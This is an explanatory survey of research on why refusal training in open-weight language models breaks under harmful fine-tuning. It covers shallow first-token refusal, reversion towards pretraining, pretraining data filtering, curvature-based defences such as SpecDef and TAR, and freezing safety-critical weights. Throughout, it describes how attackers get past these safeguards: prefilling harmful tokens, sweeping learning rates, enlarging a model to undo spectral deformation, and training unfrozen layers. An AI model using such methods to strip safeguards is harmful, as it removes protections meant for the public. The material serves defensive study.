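According to the shallow-alignment argument, harmful fine-tuning has to change very little, because refusal training leaves a model's harmful abilities intact and only adds a thin layer of behaviour that keeps them out of its answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls this layer a "wrapper". If so, harmful weights lie close to the aligned ones, and a constraint loose enough for ordinary learning will usually also allow the small change that restores compliance, whatever the constraint's shape. This would explain why Lu and colleagues' harmful run ended closer to the aligned weights than their sentiment run did.

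### Refusal in the first few tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose a harmful answer has 200 tokens, and the base model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and each later one 0.8. Refusal training could lower the first probability to 0.0005 and leave the other 199 unchanged. The whole answer would become 1,000 times less likely, but given the first token, the model would be as likely as before to write the rest. Harmful fine-tuning would then only need to restore the first probability, and the loss would be much higher on that token (7.6) than on each of the others (0.22).

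Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that real models come close to this pattern. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer already written, and fed the answers token by token to an aligned model and its base model. At each position they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token v:

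D = Σᵥ p_aligned(v) log [p_aligned(v) / p_base(v)]

D is zero where the two models assign the same probabilities. If only two tokens were possible, and one model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gave them 0.1 and 0.9, D would be 1.76. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, D was much higher over the first few tokens than over the rest of the answer.

Those few tokens strongly affect what follows. The Llama-2 base model, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The aligned chat model gave no harmful answers in that test, but when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time.

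Ordinary alignment methods give a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

Harmful fine-tuning reverses the changes that alignment made to the first few tokens of an answer. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss, the gradient and the change in the model's predictions were all largest at the start of the answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

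Deeper refusal training did not stop harmful fine-tuning, which suggests that shallowness in this sense is not the whole problem. The researchers trained the model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer could break off after up to 100 tokens and give way to a refusal. When supplied with five harmful tokens, the new model continued harmfully only 2.8% of the time. Fine-tuning on harmful data still broke it, although the attacks succeeded less often in several cases. Penalizing changes to the first tokens' probabilities during fine-tuning worked better. A model taught to interrupt itself can still write the rest of the answer, so whether it keeps that ability matters more than where the refusal appears.

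Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, separated refusal from ability more directly. They trained only the last layer of a Llama-2 base model, the matrix that turns the final hidden state into token probabilities, to imitate the aligned chat model. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the 7-billion-weight model's rate of unsafe answers fell from 66% to zero, matching the chat model. Its accuracy on school mathematics rose only from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with the chat model's 23.0%. So alignment as a whole isn't superficial, but the model could learn to refuse plainly harmful requests without any change to its earlier layers.

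The trained matrix still holds about 131 million numbers, so a change can be shallow in this sense without being small. Changing the model's output on a few tokens can also involve many weights, because the same weights are used to compute every token. Measured distances and the speed of attacks are the evidence that harmful weights are nearby, and the results on tokens offer a reason why.

### Reversion towards pretraining

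Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute the fragility of alignment to how much data each stage of training uses. They treat a language model as a compressor, because a token to which the model assigns probability p can be stored in −log₂ p bits, so lowering the training loss is the same as shortening the stored text. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so it compresses the largest datasets best.

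Their theorem considers a model fitted to a large pretraining dataset D₁, a smaller alignment dataset D₂ and a still smaller disturbance D₃, such as fine-tuning data. As D₃ grows, the model's compression of the other two changes at rates related by

rate for D₂ ≈ k × rate for D₁, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

up to a constant factor. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, alignment suffers roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiff one, pretraining, barely moves.

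The theorem is better read as an analogy for fine-tuning than as a derivation of its effects, because it rests on strong assumptions. It requires the frequencies of answers in each dataset to follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution, which the researchers name as the main theoretical limitation. It also assumes the model is trained on all three datasets together. Real training uses them in sequence, and the most recent data has a disproportionate influence for its size, which is why a brief alignment stage works at all.

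The experiments are more persuasive. Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall was also steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

In a second test, the researchers saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each one on answers written by another. Moving a model back towards an earlier checkpoint gave a lower training loss than moving it forward in all 27 comparisons. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. Earlier checkpoints may also simply write more predictable text, which any model would fit with a lower loss.

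Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the rebound without any reference to the size of the pretraining data. They track S, the probability that the model gives a safe answer, and calculate how one step of supervised fine-tuning changes it. In the simplest case, where safe and unsafe answers never share a next token and learning about one token doesn't affect the others, the change is proportional to S(1 − S)(R + D), with

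R = −S Σᵢ aᵢ² + (1 − S) Σᵢ bᵢ²

D = Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ) pᵢ

aᵢ is the probability that the next token is i given that the answer will be safe, bᵢ is the same probability for unsafe answers, and pᵢ is the frequency of token i in the training data. D, the driving force, depends on the new data. R, the rebound force, depends only on the current model.

A model might answer safely 90% of the time and begin its unsafe answers with any of ten tokens equally often. If all its refusals begin with the same token, R = −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If its refusals are also spread evenly over ten tokens, R = −0.08. Refusals that all begin the same way should therefore be the easiest to undo, and the chat models in the first-tokens experiments produce refusals of this kind.

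The rebound appears only when the new training data differs from the model's own answers. When the data matches them, D cancels R exactly. The word "force" can therefore mislead, because R doesn't make a model drift by itself.

Huang and colleagues tested the predictions on base models with up to eight billion weights. Models trained to refuse with a fixed template lost their refusals faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when the later training used only ordinary Alpaca instructions. The rebound also occurred in the other direction. Models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice recovered within a few steps of harmless training. So a model returns towards its earlier behaviour, whether that was better or worse, and if its base model answered most harmful requests, it moves back towards answering them.

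Huang and colleagues also found that reversal is incomplete. They trained models to be safe, trained them on unsafe data until their scores returned to the starting level, and then repeated the safety training. Models relearned faster when the first round of safety training had been longer. The same happened with misalignment, so a repaired model can behave well but still quickly relearn to misbehave. Ji and colleagues' account, which includes only a pull towards pretraining, doesn't predict this faster relearning. But Huang and colleagues couldn't measure R and D in models of this size, and their theory covers only limited amounts of supervised fine-tuning.

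In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments with harmless training data, safety generally recovered after an early dip. This is hard to explain if fine-tuning simply pulls a model steadily back towards its pretrained behaviour, because safety would then keep falling.

### Models that never learned the material

Redundancy and shallow alignment lead to different predictions about a model that lacks the harmful ability. Suppose two models have the same architecture, but only one has the ability. They have the same number of weights, so a constraint would leave the same number of directions free in each. If spare directions were enough to make an attack fast, both models should become harmful quickly. If attacks are fast because they uncover an existing ability, the model without it should take far longer to become harmful, since training would have to teach it the material.

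O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such pairs in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strongest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version kept flagged documents in the final stage if a trained classifier rated them harmless. Filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of tokens, and filtering caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

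The researchers then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific papers about the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this training throughout, as measured by multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge that stands in for the dangerous kind. Safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's hidden states on dangerous topics, but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The unrelated text couldn't have taught the models about those topics, so the circuit-broken models must still have had the knowledge, whereas the filtered models had never learned it.

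Filtering has limits even for knowledge. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. They also concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. They expect getting good training data to be harder than running more steps.

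Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. Knowing less about medicine did not stop the token-filtered model from learning to refuse medical questions. After identical refusal training, it refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suggest that it only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

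Filtering looks much weaker in a later experiment. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data of a model with one billion weights, then fine-tuned the model on medical papers. After only about 100,000 tokens, it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The experiment shows that how long ignorance lasts depends heavily on how researchers measure it. It doesn't refute the *Deep Ignorance* result, because predicting a paper's next word depends partly on style and common vocabulary, which a model can pick up without learning the facts that an exam tests.

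Glarou and Jaggi also trained a model on the same filtered data while periodically pushing up its loss on some of the removed documents. Attacking that model took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as attacking the model trained only on filtered data. Neither model had been trained on the removed medical documents in the usual way, so the difference must come from how the second model's weights respond to training. The absence of the ability therefore can't be the only thing that slows an attack.

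### Missing information and slow learning

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) take this point further in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. In their example, a model predicts ax from an input x that is either 1 or −1, and the right answer is always x. The model is released with a = 0, so its output is always zero and carries no information about the answer. The squared loss is ½(a − 1)², and its slope at a = 0 is −1, so one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 sets a to 1 and solves the task. The model's lack of information did not prevent this because the input already contained everything needed to solve the task.

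Rosati and colleagues then tested the *Deep Ignorance* models, using the fact that two sets of weights can give identical outputs for every input and still learn at different speeds. After 293 steps of training on the exam questions, the filtered model answered 58.5% of them correctly and the unfiltered model 68.9%. A rescaled but equivalent version of the filtered model reached 69.3%. An equivalent version of the unfiltered model learned more slowly than the original filtered one. The researchers conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once they allow for such differences.

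That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. On held-out questions, the faster version of the filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model 60.0%, so part of the gap remained, though with only three runs of each the difference is within the noise. Training on exam questions can also reward memorising answers, and 293 steps is a small fraction of the 10,000 in the original experiment. The test does establish that a recovery time measured on one version of the weights can't, by itself, show that missing knowledge caused the delay.

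The contrast with the redundancy argument is therefore weaker. The filtered models' long resistance indicates that an attack can be slow even in a large parameter space, and the absence of a harmful ability doesn't guarantee that an attack will be slow. Both arguments can also apply at once, since an intact ability would place harmful weights close to the aligned ones, and redundancy would make them hard for constraints to exclude.

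### Knowledge and willingness

The most serious objection to drawing lessons from filtered models is that most harmful fine-tuning doesn't teach rare facts. A model that can write a polite letter can also write a threatening one, and a model that can draft a bank's email can draft a fraudulent copy. No filter could remove these abilities without also removing the ability to write ordinary text, so in these cases an aligned model has only been trained to refuse requests that it is able to fulfil.

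O'Brien and colleagues tested earlier models whose developers had filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or trying to comply with harmful requests.

Even knowledge can be hard to filter out if a model can infer it from harmless text. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They classed the statement that a drug causes heart failure as safe, since patients need warnings, but classed naming a drug in response to a request to cause heart failure as harmful. They removed every harmful statement from the pretraining data and taught the model to refuse harmful requests. After fine-tuning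 on harmless data, the model complied with 43.2% of harmful requests because it could work backwards from the warnings to name a drug. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought compliance close to zero but cut accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

Li and colleagues therefore tried to use pretraining to make a model willing to refuse. They inserted a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after about every hundred words of training text, so that the model would learn to judge its own writing as it wrote. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, the attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning was 7.0%, compared with more than 75% for a conventionally trained model. This protection required the provider to mix a few safety examples into the customer's data and prompt the model to begin each answer with a verdict. When the researchers removed both measures, which anyone holding the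 weights could do, the rate rose to 79.5%.

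## The speed argument: slowing fine-tuning does not prevent it

Several defences for open-weight models choose starting weights from which harmful training is slow, in the hope that an attacker will give up before succeeding. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, treat such defences as ways of controlling how many steps training needs. They built one, SpecDef, that stops ordinary fine-tuning almost completely, but proved that an informed attacker can make training fast again with moderate overhead.

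### Why high curvature forces small steps

Curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move, matters here because it limits the size of a training step. Springer and colleagues focused on a different effect, in which curvature turns the training path towards directions that affect safety.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at 1, and a loss of

½(100a² + b²)

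The curvature is 100 along a and 1 along b. Each training step multiplies a by 1 − 100η and b by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. If η is above 0.02, a grows in magnitude at every step and training diverges. At η = 0.01, a reaches zero in one step, but b shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 459 steps to fall below 0.01. If the curvature along a were 10,000, the learning rate would have to be 100 times smaller, and b would need about 46,000 steps.

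The general result uses a number L, the fastest rate at which the gradient can change anywhere. L is at least as large as the greatest curvature at any point. With a learning rate of 1/L, training is certain to reach a point where the gradient is no longer than ε within

k = L²‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε²

steps. Here θ₀ is the starting weights and θ* is a point where the gradient is zero. Raising L a hundredfold multiplies k by 10,000. For bowl-shaped losses, an accelerated method due to Nesterov has a guarantee that grows only with the square root of L, so the same change multiplies it by about ten.

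Rosati and colleagues considered the other ways to make k large and rejected them, leaving only L. A developer can't easily increase the distance to θ*, because pretrained weights already lie close to good settings for most tasks. Trapping the model in a bad local minimum is also difficult, because such minima are rare in large networks and hard to find.

But k is an upper bound, and training may need far fewer steps. If the loss is 50a² alone, with a starting at 1 and ε = 1, the formula gives 10,000 steps, yet one step at η = 0.01 reaches the minimum exactly. High curvature therefore doesn't prove that an attack will be slow. It slows training when other weights have much lower curvature, as b does in the earlier example, because steps small enough to be safe in the steep direction are too short for the others.

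### The same behaviour from very different weights

A developer needs a way to raise the curvature without changing what the model does. Take a model that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, so that an input of 1 gives the output w₁w₂. If both weights are 1, the output is 1. Replacing them with 1,000 and 0.001 leaves the product, and so every output, unchanged. The loss for a target y is

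½(w₁w₂ − y)²

and its curvature along w₂ is w₁². That curvature has risen from 1 to 1,000,000.

If we train both versions towards an output of 2 with a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes the original model's weights to 1.1 and 1.1, and its output to 1.21. The same step takes the rescaled model's second weight from 0.001 to about 100, and the model's output to about 100,000. *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) describes the same effect in larger networks, where two models that compute the same function can differ greatly after a single update. With a learning rate of one millionth, however, the rescaled model reaches an output of 2 in a single step. Anyone who finds the right learning rate can train it quickly, because no other weight needs longer steps.

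The example also shows that distance between weights does not measure change in behaviour. The two versions are about 999 apart and behave identically, whereas the Llama model that Lu and colleagues trained on harmful data was only 0.88 from the aligned weights and gave harmful answers to most harmful prompts. The effect of a distance limit also depends partly on how the developer scaled the weights. Moving the second weight by 0.001 changes the original model's output by 0.1% but doubles the rescaled model's output.

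*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) introduced this kind of rescaling. In it, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues disputed the popular idea that networks generalise better when training ends in a flat part of the loss. They proved that, for a common type of network, any minimum with non-zero curvature has an equivalent one with arbitrarily large curvature. In their later work on filtered models, Rosati and colleagues concluded that if a defence's guarantee depends only on properties that all equivalent versions of a model share, it cannot guarantee more steps than the fastest of those versions needs.

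### From weight matrices to curvature

The largest singular value of a weight matrix is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A chain of three single weights, with output w₃w₂w₁x, illustrates its link to curvature. The gradient of the output with respect to w₁ is w₃w₂x. If w₃ rises by 1, that gradient changes by w₂x, so the middle weight determines how fast the first weight's gradient changes as the last weight changes.

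For matrices, part of the table of second derivatives has the form AWC, where W is a weight matrix and A and C depend on the data and the rest of the network. Rosati and colleagues prove that the greatest curvature is at least

a × σ₁(W) × c × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

σ₁(W) is the largest singular value of W, a and c are singular values of A and C, and the two angles measure how closely the matrices' stretching directions align. A developer can therefore raise the curvature by raising σ₁(W), unless an angle is 90 degrees, which makes the bound zero. In small random networks with σ₁(W) set to 1,000, the bound averaged 309 and the true value 580. With a single attention layer, the averages were 261 and 1,400.

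The proof is about the curvature of the network's output. It applies to the loss mainly while the loss is high, as it is when an attacker starts training a model that refuses.

### What SpecDef achieves

SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, applies this result to a finished model. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a factor α, then inserts a matrix next to each one to cancel the change. The model's outputs stay the same apart from rounding errors. In most experiments, Rosati and colleagues altered the top 25 singular values in five randomly chosen layers. Altering ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, took less than 15 seconds. Even with α set to a billion, Llama's scores on four general benchmarks changed by at most one point.

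The aim is to leave the attacker without a usable learning rate. Many language models learn nothing at rates below about one millionth because the updates are too small to have any effect. If α is a million or more, rates above that threshold should make training diverge.

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples from BeaverTails at five learning rates, three times each. They checked the model every ten steps and stopped when it gave harmful answers to more than 60% of test questions or broke down. They counted it as broken down when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled. Without SpecDef, the model passed 60% after 40 to 293 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef and α at a million, every run broke down within ten steps, and under 5% of answers were harmful. GPT-OSS-20B broke down as quickly under LoRA with α at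 10,000. The researchers also tried three optimisers that adjust their steps to the curvature and so might cope better, but all three broke the model once α was high enough.

Under SpecDef, harmful training destroys the model rather than slowing down. The researchers count this as a success because an attacker wants a model that works.

A factor that is too small can help the attacker. With α at 10,000 and a learning rate of five millionths, all three harmful runs on Llama ended at the first check, but not all had broken down. So at least one had passed 60% harmful within ten steps, whereas undefended runs took about 96. Rosati and colleagues expect this because higher curvature can mean larger gradients, which speed up training if it doesn't diverge. The two-weight model behaves the same way when it reaches its target in one step.

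The larger drawback is that SpecDef blocks all training, harmless or not. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, an earlier workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, presented this as the purpose, comparing a lock on training for any task to the digital rights management that restricts copying of films and music. People could still download and run a locked model, but they couldn't adapt it, and adapting models is one of the main reasons to want open weights. Lisa, AsFT and SafeGrad address a harder problem because they are designed to let customers' training succeed.

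### The limit theorem

The first of the limit theorem's two parts covers networks built as a chain of weight matrices with activation functions, which are simple non-linear functions, applied between them. It assumes that inputs are bounded in size, and that the activation functions have bounded first and second derivatives and don't amplify differences between inputs. Under these assumptions, changing the data or the activation functions can raise the curvature only up to a fixed ceiling, so a developer who wants to raise it without limit has to change the weights. Rosati and colleagues argue that standard language models meet these assumptions closely enough, because their inputs and normalisation layers keep values within bounds.

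The second part gives the cost of reversing such a change. Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in the defended model. For any whole number k, an attacker can bring that value down to

M^(1/k)

without changing the model's outputs, by making the model at most k times as large. If M is a million, doubling the size brings it down to 1,000, and a model six times as large brings it down to 10. A defender who raises M from a million to a trillion only doubles the size that the attacker needs to reach 10. The attacker's cost is linear in k, but it grows only with the logarithm of the defender's factor.

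The step formula from earlier helps the attacker more than the defender because it gives a number of steps that is always enough, not a minimum. Lowering L reduces that number, but raising L doesn't guarantee any delay. The formula also doesn't guarantee that the finished model is harmful, since a small gradient doesn't imply a low harmful loss, so experiments are still needed to test for harm.

In those experiments, undoing SpecDef took only modest extra memory and compute. Rosati and colleagues applied it to every layer of SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small model that normally loses its refusals within ten steps. Restoring fast training took about four times as many weights with α at 100,000, six times with α at a million and ten times with α at ten million. In the last case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. A single ordinary graphics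 card can handle this. Harmful fine-tuning needs so few steps that even a tenfold increase in compute leaves it far below what training a model from scratch requires. The theorem also shows only that the extra weights are sufficient. Undoing SpecDef may take fewer, because its designers did not try to hide the altered layers.

### Learning rates and the older defences

Rosati and colleagues' measurements support a narrower claim than their statement that the theorem applies to "any open-weight safety method maximizing convergence time for unsafe objectives". They examined the weights of several earlier defended models and found singular values close to those of the undefended model, with none above about 15. These defences don't work by raising the largest curvature, so a theorem about reducing it can't explain why they fail. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the framework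 "does not rule out these resistance methods as a class".

The evidence against the older defences is experimental. One of these defences, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning during the model's safety training, measures how harmful the result is, and adjusts the starting weights to reduce that harm, according to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026). Booster does something similar with a single simulated step.

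Rosati and colleagues tested ten such methods on models meant to have lost hazardous biological knowledge. They trained each model on 1,020 multiple-choice questions and tested it on another 255. Runs lasted at most 510 steps and ended early if accuracy passed 60% or the model broke down. The table gives the average number of steps, with final accuracy in brackets, for the undefended model and three defences. RMU is an unlearning method that disrupts the hidden states for hazardous text.

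| Model | Accuracy before | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Rate 10⁻⁵ | Rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48% | 93 (61%) | 30 (65%) | 20 (63%) | 10 (61%) |
| RMU | 26% | 510 (56%) | 40 (63%) | 30 (63%) | 23 (65%) |
| RepNoise | 33% | 510 (47%) | 40 (63%) | 30 (63%) | 33 (65%) |
| TAR | 29% | 510 (31%) | 126 (61%) | 66 (64%) | 66 (62%) |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR holds accuracy to about 31% after 510 steps, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. At five times that rate, accuracy reaches 61% in about 126 steps, which is less than one pass over the questions. Even the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model passed 60% at the highest rate in the table. A developer who tested only the lowest rate would conclude that TAR works, but an attacker can try several rates. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* had already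 cautioned against relying too heavily on safeguards meant to withstand fine-tuning.

TAR's success at the lowest learning rate may be partly due to the step limit. Multiplying the number of steps by the learning rate gives a rough measure of how much training a run contains. This is 0.00051 for the failed attack on TAR, and 0.00063 and 0.00066 for the successful attacks at the next two rates in the table. The learning rate also declined during each run, which makes the true gap wider. The failed attack may have needed more steps, which only a longer run can test.

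The step limit can't fully explain the results, however. When Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a model defended with RepNoise on BeaverTails at the lowest learning rate, it gave harmful answers to only 10% of test questions after 2,597 steps. At five times that rate, it reached 61% in 216 steps, despite less than half as much training by the same measure. When the model resisted, its gradients were very small and its loss stopped falling. The researchers suggest that such defences put the model in a region where the loss on harmful data is unusually flat, so small steps achieve little but larger ones succeed.

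The older defences do still slow the attacker. At the three higher rates in the table, attacking TAR took between three and seven times as many steps as attacking the undefended model. But even the roughly sevenfold increase, from about ten steps to about 66, adds only minutes on suitable hardware.

### Accidents and adversaries

Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, which concerns settings without an adversary, from security, which concerns people trying to remove the protection. They recommend slowing training only for safety, for example to make it harder to weaken a model's refusals by accident. They argue that, as a security measure, slowing training deters attackers with little skill or money but would not stop a state that wanted to develop weapons.

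SpecDef is poorly suited even to safety. People can accidentally remove a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, and SpecDef prevents this by making the harmless fine-tuning impossible. A more useful version would raise the curvature only for harmful data, which Rosati and colleagues propose as future work. If that version still relied on large singular values, the theorem would apply to it too.

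The theorem does not cover defences that a provider enforces during training. Rosati and colleagues exclude them because a provider with that much control has no need to manipulate curvature. A customer also cannot enlarge the model unless the provider allows it. The failures that Lu and colleagues observed in Lisa therefore need another explanation, such as redundancy or an outdated constraint.

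The theorem also assumes that the attacker can read and rewrite every weight. A model with a sealed component, such as the gate in *Gradient Immunity*, doesn't meet that assumption as long as the seal holds. Rosati and colleagues point to related techniques, including encryption and hardware that verifies which program is running, as a possible route to real security.

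## Whether safety sits in a separable part of the network

If refusal depended on an identifiable part of the weights that training could not bypass, a provider could protect it with a small constraint, by freezing that part and letting customers train the rest. Training will bypass the frozen part if the redundancy argument is right, but under the curvature argument a small guard can work if the provider keeps it up to date. Several groups have found weights, neurons or layers that a model needs in order to refuse, but it is much less clear that freezing them protects refusal.

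### Removing the weights that refusal needs

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights that matter for refusing and for little else in the Llama-2 chat models with seven and 13 billion weights. They gave each weight w two scores, one from refusals of harmful requests and one from answers to ordinary instructions:

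score = average of |w × ∂L/∂w|

Each weight's score is its value multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The score estimates how much the loss on an example would change if the weight became zero. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.2 scores 0.1. The researchers selected the weights that scored high on refusals but not on ordinary instructions.

Setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero in this way made the smaller model stop refusing almost entirely. Its average accuracy on six general benchmarks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. Random guessing would score about 37.5%, so a model scoring near 50% had lost a good part of its ability. A second method, which did less damage, ranked the components of each weight matrix by their contribution to refusals and subtracted whatever they shared with the components used for ordinary instructions. After the researchers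 removed six of the 4,096 components, the model gave no recognisable refusal to 71% of harmful prompts, and its accuracy was still 58%.

The safety-critical part is small only in relative terms, since 3% of seven billion weights is about 200 million. It also excludes weights that matter for both refusal and general language ability. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest refusal scores without first excluding these shared ones, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. Removing just the top refusal component from each matrix cut it to 38%. So the weights that matter most for refusing also matter greatly for language in general.

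*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) describes the reverse experiment, adding refusal instead of removing it. The researchers compared a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning to a version also trained with preference optimisation. They copied the activations of about 20,000 neurons from the second model into the first as it ran. This recovered over 90% of the second model's safety, while copying the same number of random neurons from the same layers did significantly worse. The 20,000 neurons were 2.9% of all neurons in Gemma, 4.4% in Mistral and 5.7% in Llama-2.

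Both experiments support separability when the model's other weights are fixed, but neither shows what happens when a customer trains that other 95%.

### Freezing selected parts

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that safety alignment mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, which a small part of the network could do. They classify 1.3% to 1.4% of a model's units as critical to safety alone, and use the term "complex" for units that serve both safety and ordinary ability. Freezing selected units during fine-tuning helped the model stay safe, but the stronger version of the freeze also covered every complex unit, which brought the frozen share to about 70% of the model. The protection was also weak on Llama 3.

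The fine-tuning data in these tests came from Alpaca and Dolly, two similar collections of ordinary instructions, so the results apply to customers who weaken refusal by accident. Freezing 70% is also a much larger constraint than the 1.3% figure seems to suggest.

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar proposal for whole layers. It identifies consecutive middle layers that let a model recognise malicious requests, such as layers 6 to 12 of the 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Freezing these layers largely preserved refusal where full fine-tuning destroyed it. But as Lee and colleagues point out, the tests used ordinary instructions or backdoor data, which trains a model to misbehave when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The tests did not use plain harmful requests paired with harmful answers.

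Lee and colleagues ran that missing test by freezing the published layers in the four models for which the original work reports them, then training everything else on 100 harmful examples. Refusal fell from above 92% to between 0 and 19%. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere gave indistinguishable results, so the chosen location offered no measurable advantage.

In a further experiment on six models, Lee and colleagues let an attack change only the first four layers. Refusal rates fell from at least 91% to 32% or less on every model. A defence that freezes only middle layers would not stop this attack, because it leaves the first four layers trainable.

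Freezing helped when few of the training examples were harmful. In the larger freeze, of the first 18 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the model learned the customer's task and still refused 74% to 92% of harmful prompts after training on data that was 5% harmful. When 15% of the data was harmful, it refused only 8% to 14%. A provider could reasonably use such a freeze against accidental contamination, but an attacker can include more harmful data.

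### Freezing the critical weights themselves

Layers are a coarse unit, and a freeze might fail because it covers the wrong weights. Wei and colleagues tested a finer one. They ranked the individual weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat by their importance to safety, froze the top-ranked ones, and fine-tuned the rest on Alpaca examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that drew no recognisable refusal afterwards:

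| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing 48% of the weights cut the rate from 53% to 34% when the model was fine-tuned on ten examples, but made no difference with 100. The frozen weights should include nearly all of the small set whose removal had destroyed refusal, so the model evidently stopped refusing even though those weights had not changed.

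This training data was also harmless, and deliberately harmful data would probably do at least as much damage. The measure counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so some of the 94% could be incoherent output from a damaged model.

Wei and colleagues hypothesise that the failure occurs because fine-tuning creates alternative pathways. They credit the idea to Andrew Lee and colleagues (2024), who studied how preference optimisation makes GPT-2, a small early language model, less toxic. That training taught the model to bypass the parts that produce toxic text but did not remove them. Later fine-tuning could bypass the weights that produce refusals in the same way.

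A toy model shows how refusal can depend on certain weights and still be lost when those weights are frozen. Suppose a model refuses whenever a + b is greater than 1, where a is the contribution of the safety-critical weights and b is the contribution of all the others. In the aligned model a = 2 and b = 0, so it refuses. Setting a to zero makes it comply, which is the pruning result. If a is instead frozen at 2 and training lowers b to −1.5, the sum is 0.5 and the model complies, even though the critical weights are unchanged.

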